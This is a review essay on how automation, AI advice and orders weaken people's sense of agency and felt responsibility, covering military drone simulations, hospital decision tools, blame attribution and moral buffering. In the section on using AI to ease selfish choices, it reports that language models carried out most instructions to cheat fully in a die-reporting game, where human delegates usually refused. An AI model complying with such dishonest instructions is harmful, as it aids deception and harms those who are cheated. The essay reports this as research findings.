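
### When a machine or a commander takes over

The best-known evidence that automation weakens the sense of agency comes from a flight simulator. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, asked 13 people at the French aerospace laboratory, none with particular expertise in flying, to steer an aircraft around others in its path. The computer did progressively more of the work:

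- The participant chose a new heading, dialled it in and pressed a button to engage it.
- The computer chose the heading, and the participant dialled it in and pressed the button.
- The computer chose the heading and dialled it in, and the participant only pressed the button.
- The computer did everything, and the participant watched.

A message then showed whether the manoeuvre had worked, and participants estimated how long the message had taken to appear. After each block of nine trials, they also rated how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 to 3. With each increase in automation, participants gave longer time estimates and lower ratings. The average within-person correlation between the two measures was −0.84.

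That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because each person's figure rests on four points, and any two measures that move steadily in opposite directions across four points will correlate strongly. In the fully automatic condition, participants also timed the message from a light and a sound instead of from their own key press. The falling ratings were accurate, because people did contribute less. The experiment shows that people notice when a machine takes over their work. It is less informative about advice, because even when the computer only chose the heading, participants had to enter it, not decide whether to accept it.

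A person following an order still performs the physical act but doesn't choose it. *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) tested 36 women in groups of three, who took turns as commander, agent and victim. The agent pressed one of two keys, one of which gave the victim a real and painful electric shock. In one condition, the agent decided for herself and earned five cents for each shock. In the other, the commander told her which key to press, and both women earned the money.

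Agents rated their responsibility at 89 percent when they chose freely and 41 percent when they followed orders. Their time estimates rose from 437 to 487 milliseconds when they followed orders, so binding weakened as well. In an earlier experiment by the same group, the estimates rose from 367 to 426 milliseconds.

The commanders' ratings and time estimates suggest that they felt responsible for the shocks they ordered but had little sense of agency over them. They rated their responsibility at 81.5 percent, almost as high as the free agents did. But their time estimates were about the same when they gave the orders (477 milliseconds) as when they merely watched an agent choose (475).

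Binding doesn't always weaken under orders, though. *Influence of voluntary action and outcome valence on the sense of agency* reports an experiment with 27 people that found no significant overall difference in binding between choosing freely and obeying.

Military training also influences how orders affect binding. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) found that orders weakened binding in civilian students and senior officer cadets, but not in junior cadets or privates. Junior cadets already had weaker binding than civilians when they chose freely, so there was less for orders to reduce.

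### The Belgian drone experiments

Researchers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels have most extensively studied the sense of agency and felt responsibility of people who receive AI advice on moral decisions. In their experiments, cadets and officers play drone operators who decide whether to attack.

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023), in *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, showed 31 cadets a radar grid with 100 groups of ten allies and at most one enemy. Five allies would die if the cadets left the enemy alone, but an attack that killed the enemy might also kill allies nearby. In the moral trials, an attack endangered 10, 20 or 30 allies, with a probability of death between 10 and 50 percent. For example, an attack that put 20 allies at a 40 percent risk would kill eight on average, so fewer allies would die if the cadets held fire. With ten allies at a 20 percent risk, an attack would kill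 two on average, so fewer would die if the cadets attacked.

Each cadet did one block with only a blue area marking the danger zone, one with an added scale showing the risk to allies, and one with a recommendation to attack or not. The recommendation was always for the option with the lower expected losses. After each block, cadets rated their responsibility for their decisions from −100 to 100. The average rating was 84.1 without advice, 71.7 with the risk scale and 58.6 with the recommendation.

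The risk scale lowered felt responsibility by 12 points, even though it contained no recommendation. Factual help may therefore be enough to make people feel that a decision is less their own. The difference between the risk scale and the recommendation wasn't quite significant, so it is unclear whether a recommendation lowers felt responsibility further.

The decisions barely changed. Cadets attacked in 54 percent of moral trials on average, and the kind of help they had did not significantly affect this rate. Over all trials, they chose the option with the lower expected losses 94.1 percent of the time without advice, 92.6 percent with the risk scale and 95.8 percent with the recommendation. Only the difference between the risk scale and the recommendation was significant, though Salatino and colleagues conclude that the system changed moral choices. The more relevant comparison is between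 the recommendation and no advice, and that gain of 1.7 percentage points could easily be chance. The researchers had expected cadets who felt less responsible to attack more, but found no clear sign of it.

Binding didn't change with the level of help either. It was weaker in the moral trials, where people judged the gap to be 119 milliseconds shorter than it was on average, compared with about 146 in the other trials. The researchers had expected the opposite, and they acknowledge that their program may not have spread the three delays evenly across the types of trial. If the moral trials included more of the 800-millisecond delays, that alone would have led people to give longer estimates. The unevenness could explain the whole result if many cadets had the same order of delays, but it should mostly have cancelled out across the 31 cadets if the program shuffled the delays afresh for each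 one.

In their next experiment, reported in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) had cadets make decisions without an AI, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one. The AIs' input influenced decisions in the moral trials. Binding was stronger in the moral trials, the reverse of the radar result. The cadets said they felt less responsible with either AI than without one.

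That last finding suggests that having an adviser matters, whatever it recommends. It doesn't show whether people use AI to escape guilt, because holding fire can also lead to deaths, and a cadet might want to share the blame for either choice.

The stronger binding in moral trials could reflect a greater sense of agency when more is at stake, or it could be an effect of attention. Gutzeit and colleagues note that people absorbed in a demanding task may pay less attention to the passing of time, and so give shorter estimates. Moral trials are more demanding, and cadets in the radar experiment took 4.6 seconds over them, compared with less than 3 over the others. But attention can't explain the weaker binding in that experiment, so the two results remain hard to reconcile.

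Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, then added time pressure. The 36 cadets and officers had 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack, with and without an AI recommendation. After each decision, they saw a picture of the outcome and then rated how responsible they felt. They attacked in 96 percent of the trials where an attack was clearly justified, 2 percent of those where it clearly wasn't and 60 percent of the moral trials. The paper reports no effect of the AI or the time limit on these rates.

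Felt responsibility did fall, from an average of 75.2 without the AI to 69.1 with it. It also fell from 73.3 with a 15-second limit to 70.8 with a 4-second limit. In the moral trials, the shorter limit lowered it from 73.8 to 70.3.

In a later preprint, *Split-Second Decisions*, some of the AI's recommendations were obviously wrong. Cadets and officers made the wrong choice more often when the AI recommended it, but high time pressure did not increase this effect. They felt less responsible for their decisions when they had the AI's advice, especially under high time pressure, but their sense of responsibility seemed to recover when the AI made a mistake.

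The recovery may have occurred because people who rejected the bad advice felt that the decision was now entirely their own, or because people who followed it realised too late that they should have known better. Comparing the ratings of these two groups would distinguish between the explanations. Both require people to notice the error, and the errors in this experiment were easy to see, so the results give little reason to expect a similar recovery when a wrong recommendation looks right.

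The moral trials may also have been less evenly balanced than intended. According to the preprint's supplement, five officers judged 55 difficult scenarios, and the researchers kept 15 in which at least one officer would attack. The officers chose to attack 20 percent of the time, which the supplement describes as a sign of hesitation. If that figure refers to the 15 scenarios, exactly one officer favoured attacking in each and the other four did not, which suggests that the scenarios had a fairly clear answer.

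### How large the effects are

Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino (2026), in *Exploring human-autonomous interactions*, list a "responsibility shift" among the drawbacks of autonomous systems and cite their own experiments for it. The shift appears in all of these experiments, but its size varies widely. The table converts the ratings to a 0–100 scale so that readers can compare the drone experiments with the one on orders.

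| Experiment | What changed | Rating before | Rating after | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electric shocks | Orders instead of free choice | 89 | 41 | 48 |
| Radar grid | Recommendation added | 92.1 | 79.3 | 13 |
| Radar grid | Risk scale added | 92.1 | 85.9 | 6 |
| Time pressure | AI added | 87.6 | 84.6 | 3 |
| Time pressure | 4 seconds instead of 15 | 86.6 | 85.4 | 1 |

The experiments used different questions and different people, so only large differences between rows are informative. Orders lowered felt responsibility far more than any AI did. People with AI advice still rated their responsibility about four-fifths of the way up the scale or higher.

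The six-point fall in the time-pressure experiment is 3 percent of the original 200-point scale. The paper gives an effect size, partial eta squared, of 0.25, which researchers conventionally call large. This statistic compares a difference with how much it varies from person to person, so even a tiny drop can produce a large effect size if most people show it. The published test result implies that the true average fall is probably between about 2 and 10 points, and that roughly seven in ten participants rated themselves lower with the AI. The effect is probably real, but nobody has shown that a fall of this size changes what an operator does.

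The radar experiment found a fall four times as large, perhaps because cadets gave only one rating per block. A cadet rating a whole block may think mainly about whether she had help and adjust her answer accordingly, while a participant who has just seen the outcome of one attack may think more about the attack. If so, the smaller figure better reflects how people feel when they decide, and the larger one better reflects how they describe their work afterwards.

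The effect of the time limit is smaller still, and it averages over trials with and without the AI, so it may only show that people feel less responsible for any rushed decision. To show that time pressure strengthens the effect of advice, researchers would have to find that the AI lowers felt responsibility more at 4 seconds than at 15. The time-pressure paper doesn't report this comparison. *Split-Second Decisions* does describe a larger fall under high pressure. It is the only direct evidence here that time pressure and advice reinforce each other, and it covers people's reported feelings rather than their choices.

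Acute stress may itself affect the sense of agency. Salatino and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Christensen and colleagues in which fear and anger weakened binding. A frightened operator might therefore show weaker binding even without a machine. An experiment on stress and AI advice would need a stressed group that receives no advice to separate the effect of stress from the effect of advice.

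### Why the two measures disagree

In the radar experiment, advice lowered the cadets' stated responsibility but did not change intentional binding, the implicit measure of agency. Salatino and colleagues describe this as a split between explicit and implicit agency, but they asked the cadets how responsible they felt, not how much control they felt. A cadet could feel fully in control of her choice and still think that the machine shared responsibility for it. Berberian and colleagues did ask people how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre, and those ratings changed together with binding.

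The two measures also referred to different events. In the radar task, a cadet chose, confirmed the choice with another key press, and then heard a tone. Binding measured the gap between the confirming press and the tone, which was unrelated to who lived or died, while her rating covered her decisions to attack or hold fire. Advice could easily affect how she felt about a decision without changing her experience of causing the tone.

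This would also help explain why binding weakened in the flight simulator and under orders. The autopilot took over part of the action and the commander took away the choice, while a recommendation does neither. *Context-induced contrast and assimilation effects in explicit and implicit measures of agency* (Ma, Hommel and Chen, 2019) also concludes that binding and stated agency draw on different information. Someone rating her responsibility can consider that an adviser was involved, whether or not that knowledge affects her perception of time.

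The choice of participants may have hidden an effect on binding as well. If a direct order doesn't weaken binding in junior cadets, a recommendation probably won't either. The cadets in the radar experiment were in their third and fourth years, so it isn't clear how far this applies to them. Training may also change how refusing feels. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* reports that officer cadets had a weaker implicit sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed orders, even when the aim was to help someone. If cadets treat a recommendation like an order, rejecting it may not make them feel more in control.

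### Taking back control of a car

People who lose their sense of agency might fail to step in when a machine goes wrong. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* mentions this loss as a proposed explanation for why operators sometimes can't take back control, and cites the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 as examples of that problem. Drivers of partly automated cars face the same problem daily. They have delegated the steering but must be ready to take over, so their position differs from that of an officer who has to approve each strike.

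MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes research on what makes drivers take back control of a self-driving car. Drivers who trusted the system more were less likely to stay aware of their surroundings. Drivers generally accepted responsibility while the car drove itself, but their sense of agency did not significantly affect whether they intended to take control in an emergency.

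The researchers infer that many drivers may feel encouraged to avoid their responsibility to intervene. A simpler explanation fits the findings at least as well, which is that drivers accept the responsibility but trust the car too much to keep watching the road. Intentions also don't reliably predict what someone will do when she has only a second to act. Still, the result counts against the idea that restoring a driver's sense of agency would be enough to make her intervene.

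Wen and colleagues describe a study in which a car successfully reminded drivers to hold the wheel and look at the road, but some still failed to stop it from hitting an object in front of them. Wen and colleagues conclude that drivers must be mentally engaged in driving, and suggest that a stronger sense of agency would help. These drivers may also have seen the object and expected the car to brake, in which case they needed a more accurate idea of what the car could do.

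## Emotional load and moral buffering

If AI advice makes people feel less responsible for a decision, it may also make the decision less painful. Whether that is good depends on the kind of pain it removes.

A doctor with one intensive-care bed and two patients who need it may face decision conflict in addition to her workload. Decision conflict is the feeling of being torn between the two patients before she chooses. If the patient she turns away dies, she may feel regret, the wish that she had chosen differently, even if she still thinks her choice was reasonable. Guilt includes the belief that she did wrong, perhaps because she didn't read one of the files properly.

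Andrew Jameton defined moral distress in 1984, and *Difficult decisions in pediatric practice and moral distress* sums it up as "I know what I should do, but I cannot do it." A doctor would feel it if a hospital rule made her follow a computer's ranking that she was sure was wrong. Repeated episodes can leave what *Moral Distress and Pediatric Palliative Care* describes as a "moral residue", which may harm clinicians' health and the care they give.

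Moral injury is lasting psychological harm from doing, allowing or witnessing something that violates one's deepest moral beliefs. *Compromised Conscience*, a review of research on firefighters, paramedics and police officers, lists military events that may cause it, including harming civilians, being unable to protect women and children, and betrayal by one's own organisation. Moral injury differs from fear-based trauma, and a person can suffer it without having been in danger.

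These forms of strain can occur together. *Characterizing Moral Injury and Distress in US Military Surgeons* (Ryu, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports on 20 surgeons who had served close to the fighting in Afghanistan and Iraq. Some of their distress came from second-guessing their own decisions, which is close to regret, and some came from rules that forced them to transfer civilian patients, a typical source of moral distress. An AI recommendation might have eased the second-guessing, but it would not have changed the rules.

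### Should advice make hard decisions easier?

The case for relieving this strain is that much of it does no moral good. Fear doesn't help an officer judge whether an approaching vehicle is hostile, and exhaustion doesn't help a doctor judge who needs the bed, but either can lead to a bad choice. Alarm may have misled the petty officer on the Vincennes who reported that a climbing airliner was descending. Advice can supply a step that someone would otherwise have to work out while frightened or tired, leaving her more attention for the rest of the decision.

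Relief may also keep good people in their jobs. According to *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?*, doctors and nurses report more stress when they feel unfit to oversee moral decisions, and this stress can lead to burnout and resignation. Some guilt is also undeserved, and a doctor who made the best choice available does not help the patient who died by lying awake over it for years. The philosopher John Danaher argues that relief from such choices can be welcome.

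The argument against relieving emotional distress is that some discomfort makes people careful. The thought of killing a child may make an officer look at the video again, ask for more time or refuse to fire. If a machine makes that thought less distressing, she may approve strikes she would otherwise have refused, even though her values haven't changed. Guilt afterwards can also be useful, because it may lead her to admit a mistake and find out how it happened.

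*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) develops this worry into the idea of a moral buffer. A moral buffer is something between a person and the harm she causes, such as a screen or an automated recommendation, that makes the harm feel less like her own doing. Cummings distinguishes it from what the psychologist Albert Bandura calls moral disengagement, in which people stop censuring themselves so that they can behave badly. The buffer makes disengagement easier, and people may treat a computer as responsible without realising that they are doing so.

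One of Cummings's examples is APACHE, a program that hospitals use to judge when further treatment would be futile. Its designers recommend using it only for consultation. But if its recommendations prove accurate for years, overworked staff may come to follow them by default. A doctor could then tell herself that the computer had turned off the life support, although the hospital never formally delegated the decision. Cummings presents this as a risk, not as something researchers had observed. She also criticises a missile-planning program whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog, because it made planning people's deaths feel more like a game.

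Much of Cummings's evidence is about distance. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an experimenter told participants to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. Cummings reports that 35 percent refused when the victim was out of contact and 70 percent when he was in sight. But the 70 percent figure comes from a version in which participants had to hold the victim's hand on a metal plate. When he was only in the same room, 60 percent refused, which is still a large effect. *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing* (Katz, McManus and colleagues, 2026) also finds that people feel less bad about killing from a distance.

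However, people can receive AI advice without being distant from their targets, and can be distant without receiving it. An officer may get an AI recommendation while watching her target on live video, and a bomber crew may use no AI and still see nobody. Research on distance therefore supports Cummings's warning about screens and long-range weapons better than her warning about recommendations. To support the warning about recommendations, she cites interviews with 29 computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for errors. The interviews suggest that people can shift responsibility to a machine, but they don't show that people then do more harm.

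The worry has become more pressing as armies adopt AI. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) warns that commanders may use AI as "a pretext for surrendering their own responsibility for judgment". He thinks competition with China adds to the danger, because commanders who fear being too slow may see hesitation as weakness.

Each view could be right about a different feeling. Ideally, advice would calm an officer's fear for her own life without weakening her reluctance to kill. Researchers have rarely measured these feelings separately, and most evidence from people at work is about workload.

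### Workload and wellbeing in hospitals

*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviews 21 studies with 2,885 participants. Most used a version of the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about how demanding, rushed and frustrating a task feels.

The clearest benefits came from software that does paperwork. Thirteen studies tested programs that listen to a consultation and draft the notes. When the reviewers pooled three of them, the odds of burnout were about half as high with the software, although the clinicians were mostly volunteers who had adopted it early. These programs don't advise clinicians on what to do for a patient, so the results aren't evidence that advice brings relief.

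Tools that advise had mixed results:

| Tool | Setting | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis alerts | Children's emergency department, 40 staff | Workload rose from 43 to 57 |
| Detection of prostate cancer on MRI | Hospital radiology, 91 cases | No significant change in workload; time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes |
| Guidance on massive blood transfusion | Simulation, 44 doctors and nurses | Workload was 57.1, against 64.5 with a paper version |
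| Guidance for children's doctors | Simulation, 32 doctors | Mental demand was 6.3, against 11.8 without the tool |

The two tools that reduced strain did so in single-session simulations. The transfusion study also compared software with paper, so it shows the benefit of a better format more than of advice. The sepsis alerts and the MRI software were used with real patients, while staff had many other demands on their attention. That may be why they didn't help, but there are too few studies to be sure. The sepsis study compared workload before and after the alerts were introduced, so it can't rule out that the department became busier for other reasons. Gong and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence on advisory tools as very low.

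Workload is also a poor guide to emotion, since a doctor can find a decision easy and still feel terrible about it. The review looked for measures of workload and burnout, so it can't show whether advice reduces decision conflict, regret or guilt. The Asch-style experiment on moral dilemmas found no effect of AI answers on mood or workload. *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* is more encouraging. Clinicians reported better wellbeing and lower mental load when an AI tool had organised information about a patient before they met, especially if they had many patients to assess. But this was an association, and the benefit may have come from knowing more about the patient rather than from sharing the decision with the AI.

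Some evidence suggests that advice can improve care, which is part of the argument that it eases emotional load. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* describes a study of 6,848 patients with pneumonia, whose odds of dying within 30 days were 38 percent lower when doctors had decision support built into their routine. This doesn't show that the doctors felt calmer or that feeling calmer helped them, because better information could explain the whole result.

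The same review describes a system that prompted clinicians to talk with seriously ill patients about their illness. The rate of recorded conversations rose from 3.4 to 13.5 percent. Such conversations are often painful, and clinicians may put them off. Here, AI advice led clinicians towards an uncomfortable duty, the opposite of what a moral buffer does.

Bodily measurements might reveal strain that questionnaires miss. *An adaptive simulation intervention decreases emergency physician physiologic stress* reports a trial without AI, in which 40 of 81 emergency doctors received simulation training during the Covid-19 pandemic. The researchers measured heart-rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, which tends to fall under stress. After the training, it was about 12 milliseconds higher in the trained doctors than in the others, but the two groups reported similar anxiety.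 AI advice might likewise reduce physical stress without changing how people say they feel. However, breathing and metabolism also affect heart-rate variability, as Peabody, Ryznar and colleagues (2023) note in *A Systematic Review of Heart Rate Variability as a Measure of Stress*. Comparable measurements of people taking AI advice on moral decisions seem to be very rare or nonexistent.

### When advice adds to the strain

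A recommendation can add to a doctor's work. Besides examining the child and deciding what to do, a doctor who gets a sepsis alert has to read it, check whether it fits what she sees and, if she disagrees, be ready to justify herself to a colleague or an inquiry. Gong and colleagues call the work of checking "verification burden". It could explain why the sepsis alerts increased workload, but none of the 21 studies measured it with a validated questionnaire. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Developing a Future‐Ready Nursing Workforce* lists nurses' uncertainty about who is accountable as a limitation of decision support and adds that stress from using the technology may cancel out some of the time it saves.

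Advice can also cause moral distress if people feel unable to reject it. Clej, Fizedean and colleagues (2026), in *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, surveyed 239 nurses at a Romanian hospital that was introducing AI risk scores and prompts. The survey included an item on whether they felt pressured to follow a system's recommendation against their own clinical judgement. Nurses with more moral distress had a stronger intention to override alerts, as did those with more alert fatigue, the numbness that comes from seeing too many warnings. On a scale from 8 to 40, the intention to override averaged 9.4 among nurses with low alert fatigue and 18.9 among those with high fatigue.

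The survey can't show that the alerts caused the distress. Only 47 of the nurses had received formal training on the tools, and a nurse who was exhausted for other reasons might have answered all the questions more negatively. The questions also overlap, because someone who feels pushed into following bad recommendations will probably say she would like to override them. Still, the indirect link between alert fatigue and overriding, through moral distress, was weaker among nurses who felt safe speaking up in their teams. That makes sense if the distress comes more from having to keep quiet about a disagreement than from the disagreement itself.

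The nurses with the least fatigue and distress were also the least inclined to override alerts. Clej and colleagues call this group "over-trusting", but didn't test whether these nurses would accept a wrong alert. The nurses may have stopped worrying because they let the alerts guide their decisions, or they may have worked on calmer wards with fewer useless warnings.

### Drone crews

Drone crews may be the best test of moral buffering because they kill through a screen from far away. Cummings cites the military psychologist Dave Grossman, who found virtually no cases of people refusing to fire from a distance, but people who fire easily may still feel guilty afterwards.

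*Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a 2026 review, treats moral injury as central to the psychological problems of drone operators. "We're not playing a video game here", one operator said. Operators may watch a man for a long time, seeing his daily routine and his family, before killing him, and may then have to review the strike in high-definition footage.

What operators see may therefore matter more than how far away they are. If so, an officer who approves names from a list has more protection from guilt than a drone operator, because she sees less of the people she helps to kill. One of the Lavender sources described spending about 20 seconds on each target. AI adds to the moral buffer here by replacing the long period of watching, as well as by giving the officer something to blame.

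The research on drone crews doesn't separate the effects of AI advice from those of remote killing. Advice might protect an operator from moral injury by making her feel that she shared the decision, but it might also worsen the injury if she learns that she killed a civilian because she trusted the AI's label. In the Belgian drone experiments, people's sense of responsibility seemed to recover when the AI made a mistake. That was a simulation, but it suggests that this protection could fail once an operator discovers what she has done.

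### Using AI to ease a selfish choice

People might also turn to AI deliberately because it lets them act selfishly with less guilt. The most direct evidence comes from experiments on delegation, not advice.

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) ran 13 experiments. In the first, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a program report for them, and the researchers assigned each of them one of three ways to instruct it: writing a rule for each number, choosing one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from, or setting a dial with seven positions from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

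About 95 percent of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with 75 percent of those who wrote rules, 50 percent of those who chose examples and 15 percent of those who set the dial. The results were almost the same in a second experiment with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate.

If people were as careless with the dial as they were when writing rules, random clicking would explain at most about 21 of the 85 percentage points of dishonesty on the dial. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so someone who clicked at random would usually have counted as a cheat. People who wrote rules had to enter all six numbers correctly to count as honest, and 75 percent did, so at most a quarter of them were careless.

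Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make cheating feel less wrong. Someone who writes "if I roll a 2, report a 6" has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave it to the machine. *Tempted to cheat?*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview about the research, compares the second case to telling someone to "minimize my tax burden" and looking the other way. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments didn't confirm it directly. The researchers asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern.

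How people could instruct the delegate mattered more than whether it was a machine. When 390 people wrote instructions for the die game in ordinary language, about a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, and people didn't ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked humans. In a tax game where undeclared income reduced a donation to the Red Cross, people wanted machine delegates to declare 82.9 percent of their income and human delegates to declare 85.0 percent.

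Human delegates carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money, while language models from 2023 and 2024 carried out about 60 to 95 percent. A person with a selfish aim may therefore do more harm by delegating to a machine than to another person, even if the machine doesn't make her more selfish. But after trying both delegating and doing the task themselves, 74 percent of people said they would prefer to do it themselves in future.

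Delegation can also lead to less selfish behaviour. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports more cooperation in a game about avoiding a shared loss.

Tontrup and Sprigman (2025), in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, studied whether people use AI to shift responsibility. Participants divided $10 between themselves and another person, and could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. Using ChatGPT made the experiment take much longer, but about 35 percent of participants still chose it. Those who did gave away significantly less money. The researchers offered a control group an ordinary computer program with the same procedure to separate the effect of the AI from that of the extra step.

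Participants chose whether to involve ChatGPT, so those who did may already have wanted to keep more. However, people with a more generous disposition, who would normally give more, were more likely to involve it. This fits the idea that ChatGPT eased guilt that selfish people wouldn't have felt as strongly. People who thought the AI bore more responsibility for the transfer were also more likely to use it.

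Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, removed the selfish motive by making participants' pay independent of their choice. The 5,639 participants faced a choice between two real donations, a $5 mosquito net for one child or $7 worth of vitamin A supplements for seven children. They could decide for themselves or delegate, either to an AI or to another participant, depending on their group. In the first experiment, 17 percent of those offered an AI delegated, compared with 6.75 percent of those offered a human. In the second, which had a larger and more representative sample, the figures were 27.8 and 18.3 percent.

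People delegated more when they found the choice hard. In the second experiment, 41 percent of those who rated it very difficult delegated, compared with 17 percent of those who rated it very easy. This suggests that people may want relief from decision conflict even when they have nothing to gain, although some may have called the choice difficult to justify avoiding it. Those who delegated also rated their responsibility 0.76 points lower on a five-point scale, and the difference was 0.24 points larger when the delegate was an AI. But people who dislike responsibility may be more likely to delegate.

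Hüholt and Szech suggest that AI makes it easier to shift responsibility because its moral abilities are uncertain, so people can persuade themselves that it will choose well. In the second experiment, some participants knew that their donation was hypothetical. People who could delegate to an AI rated AI's moral abilities at 2.81 out of 5 on average when the donation could be real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. There was no such difference among people who could delegate to a human. People also delegated to AI more often when the donation could be real (29.7 percent, against 25.9), but delegated to humans less often (15.9 percent, against 20.7).

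The reasons people gave in the first experiment suggest a more innocent explanation. The published percentages imply that 13 people delegated to the AI to hand over responsibility, and 12 delegated to a human for that reason. But 30 people chose the AI because they thought it would decide better, and only one person said that about a human. Most of the extra delegation to AI therefore came from people who said they trusted its judgement. Some may have been deceiving themselves, as Hüholt and Szech suspect, but the difference in ability ratings is too small to show that most were.

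### From delegation to advice

These results apply only loosely to an officer who receives advice. She still has to approve the strike herself, so she can't leave the harmful detail to the machine as people with the dial could. *Bad machines corrupt good morals*, an earlier review by Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), concluded that AI advisers may not yet corrupt people more than human advisers do, and that AI delegates are more worrying. In the die game by Leib and colleagues, advice to lie worked equally well from a human and an AI, which supports the point about advisers. In the Belgian radar experiment, AI advice made cadets feel less responsible, but they didn't attack significantly more often.

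A commander who demands more targets, or lowers the score at which a system marks someone as a militant, is a closer match for the person setting the dial, because the commander asks for a result without choosing who will die. The officer who reviews each name is more like the human delegates, most of whom refused to cheat. If this comparison is right, moral buffering may be stronger in the people who set up a targeting system than in those who take its advice. Almost none of the experiments on advice have studied the people who set up the system.

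Advice becomes more like delegation when people can approve it with one click and nobody expects them to refuse, as Cummings feared would happen with APACHE. Time pressure could have this effect by leaving an officer no chance to form her own view. Stress might also make people more eager for relief from the decision, since people delegated the donation decision more often when they found it hard. But the delegation experiments didn't put people under acute stress, and the stakes were small. Cheating fully in the die game earned 25 cents more than being honest. People's willingness to let a machine tell a small lie for them is weak evidence about how they would feel if its recommendation killed someone.

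## Blame from others and its effect on the next decision

An officer who approves a strike on an AI's recommendation may feel less guilty because the machine was involved, but other people may not blame her any less. If the strike kills civilians, an inquiry, a court or the public will decide how much to blame her, and she knows this when she decides. If she expects more blame for rejecting the advice than for following it, she has a reason to follow it whether or not it is right.

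### How observers divide the blame

Experiments seem to conflict on whether working with an AI raises or lowers the blame a person receives. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that it raises the blame. In four experiments, 1,801 people read about an employee who approved bank loans in a team with either a colleague or an AI. An audit had found the team responsible for an error, such as discriminating against applicants. Participants divided responsibility between the two team members on a slider from 0 to 100, where 50 was an even split.

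When participants judged somebody else, they gave the employee about 65 out of 100 points of responsibility if the partner was an AI and 51 to 55 if it was a colleague. When they imagined being the employee, they gave themselves 48 to 59 points with an AI and 41 to 48 with a colleague. So people also took more responsibility themselves when the partner was an AI, but the split was close to even. They put slightly more than half of the responsibility on a colleague, but mostly did not do so with an AI.

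Nyilasy and colleagues think people see an AI as less free to choose than a person, and so blame the human who could have questioned it. In the experiment that measured this, the AI's perceived autonomy statistically accounted for about 44 percent of the effect. Its perceived ability to understand, plan or tell right from wrong explained none of it.

The slider makes the main result hard to interpret, because any responsibility that people withhold from the AI goes to the human. Suppose an observer rating each party on a separate scale would give the employee 60 out of 100 for responsibility, a colleague 60 and an AI 30. On the slider, the employee would get 50 beside the colleague and 67 beside the AI, although the observer blames her equally in both cases. The experiments show that people hold an AI less responsible than a colleague, but not that they would punish the employee more.

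In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) found that an AI lowers the human's share of responsibility. They asked 746 people to rate a driver and the driver's AI assistant on separate scales from −100 to 100. After a crash, people rated the driver 28 points less responsible if the assistant had been active rather than inactive. The assistant's rating was 47 points higher if it had been active, but still well below the driver's. When the driver avoided a crash, the active assistant's rating rose by 137 points and roughly equalled the driver's, so the assistant got more credit for a good outcome than blame for a bad one. It made no difference whether the assistant spoke or vibrated the steering wheel.

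Another 194 people read about a crash in a car with a plain warning device instead of an AI. Longin and colleagues conclude that people share responsibility with an AI but not with a plain instrument, even though they describe both as tools. The device's responsibility rating supports this conclusion, since it fell slightly when the device was active. The conclusion is less certain for the driver. Her rating fell by 17 points with the plain device, and the margin of error for that drop (6 to 29 points) overlaps with the margin for the drop with the AI (17 to 38). Any working warning system may lead people to hold a driver less responsible.

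Punishment is a stricter test of blame than a rating, because people may call someone responsible without wanting to punish them. In Leib, Köbis and Soraperra's *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), decision-makers either kept 100 points or kept 60 and gave 40 to a climate charity. Some had first read advice from a person or from GPT-4. A representative sample of 633 Americans then learned what each decision-maker had chosen and any advice they had read. These participants could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point spent took three from the decision-maker.

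| What the selfish decision-maker had read | Points spent on punishment |
| --- | --- |
| No advice | 5.4 |
| Human advice to be selfish | 4.4 |
| AI advice to be selfish | 4.3 |
| Human advice to be generous | 6.2 |
| AI advice to be generous | 6.0 |

Selfish advice reduced the punishment by about a fifth, whether it came from a human or an AI. The experiment was large enough to rule out a difference between the two of more than about a third of a point. Evaluators rated people who followed selfish AI advice as more responsible than those who followed the same advice from a human, but only by 2 points out of 100. They also spent about half a point more on punishing generous people who had defied selfish advice than on punishing those who had followed generous advice. Going against advice therefore seems to carry a small penalty of its own, even when the advice was to be selfish.

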